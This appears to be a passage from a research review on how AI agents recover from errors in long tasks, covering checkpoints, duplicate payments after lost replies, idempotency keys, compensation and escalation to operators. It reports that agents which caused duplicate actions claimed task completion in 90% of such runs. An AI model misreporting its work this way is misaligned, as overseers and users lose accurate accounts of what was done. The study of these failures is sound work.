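If a recovery mechanism restores an agent's conversation to an earlier point but not its files, the agent will have a false picture of its work. Without a note about what went wrong, it may also repeat the mistake. But restoring the conversation probably helps by removing earlier mistakes from the agent's context, since Sinha and colleagues found that such mistakes can lead to more.

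The trial gave the agents help they would lack in most real work. The program that assessed each submission had the full list of requirements and reported the first one the agent had missed. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on such outside validation to identify a stalled run. They designed both the method and the benchmark on which it did best. Even at 87.8%, an agent would have to eliminate more than nine tenths of its remaining failures to reach 99%.

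### Why a restored agent may pay twice

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at step 45, pays an invoice at step 50, damages a file at step 55 and then returns to the checkpoint. The payment provider still has the money, but the restored conversation ends before the payment. Unless the agent's note mentions the payment, the agent will reach the same point in its plan and pay again.

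Programmers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, so repeating it does no harm. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection can fail with AI agents because a model writes its request again after a restart, perhaps with slightly different wording, and a key computed from the original request may not match the new one.

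The same problem arises without checkpoints whenever a connection drops after a service has carried out a request but before its reply arrives. The agent sees only an error. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* with simulated business services. They ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They counted recovery only where the agent had succeeded without the fault. In the main experiment, two small Llama models succeeded in 84% of normal runs and recovered from 47% of the faults. When the software automatically retried failed requests, 53% of the runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

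Recovery depended on when the fault occurred. The next table gives recovery rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks.

| Moment of the fault | Software retries automatically | Software checks before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change begins | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

Faults partway through a change were the hardest to repair because they left the service in neither its old state nor its new one. Checking first solved only one of the four tasks. In another task, an interrupted operation left a lock file behind, and every retry failed because nothing in the procedure removed the file.

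Rabanser and colleagues found that most models cope well with simulated tool faults, measured as an agent's success rate with faults divided by its success rate without them. That ratio was only 0.47 in the main experiment by Sah and colleagues. A likely reason is that the faults in this experiment struck at the most ambiguous moment and every duplicate counted as a failure.

Stronger models handle a lost reply much better if the software lets them decide whether to retry. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services. The six strongest duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs with a lost reply, because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. The models were explicitly told to make every action happen exactly once.

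Checking first doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends another, and then both go through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. Waiting wasn't a reliable fix either, since all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Without a known limit on how long a request can take, no procedure that only checks and retries can guarantee that an action happens exactly once.

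Keys prevent most duplicates. When Li let every service accept them, agents used them without prompting in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action and keep it for any retries.

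These rates apply only after a fault, so they don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. The duplicates are hard to notice. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Compensation and handing over

An agent can try to cancel out an action that has taken effect, for instance by refunding a charge or deleting a duplicate ticket. Database engineers call a series of steps with prepared counteractions a saga. Every step needs a counteraction, which can itself fail halfway.

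There is little evidence on how much compensation helps agents with long tasks. Li lists several designs, including SagaLLM, Atomix and Cordon, that would let agents reverse actions or group them into transactions. Sah and colleagues left compensation out of their comparison because the agents had no prepared counteractions. They also left out checkpoints, since nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service and restore it later. For actions on outside services, both mechanisms are still mostly design proposals.

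A person can sometimes find out what the agent can't. In Li's experiment, agents could ask a simulated operator who knew the true state of every failed request. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of cases with a fault and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could look up past actions, they mostly relied on those lookups and caused duplicates in 28% to 31%. Real operators may be slower and less well informed.

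Extra safeguards can discourage an agent from asking its operator. Li added software that told the model any retry would be checked first. When requests were still in transit, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the check couldn't detect those requests either.

Agents repair about half of their errors alone, usually within a few steps, so handing every error to a person would waste people's time. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors the agent would not fix. The others would not have been passed to a person at that point. The researchers did not test whether intervening would have saved the tasks.

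### Training models to recover

A model trained only on flawless demonstrations gets no examples of recovering from mistakes. Developers can instead train it on runs in which an agent makes a mistake, recognises it and continues correctly.

Several projects try to improve recovery through training. PALADIN trains models to recover from tool failures, and GUI-Reflection trains graphical-interface agents to reflect on and correct their errors. RoTS generates artificial examples of recovery for such agents. *ReflectPO* adds examples of reflection and recovery to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Without this training, Qwen3-8B corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

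Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher repair rate shows that recovery can improve from one model to the next, but not that training for recovery caused the improvement. To test this, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with recovery examples and one without, and compare them on long tasks. They would also have to count how many correct steps each copy changes to incorrect ones, because a model that learns to look for mistakes may start to see them in correct steps.
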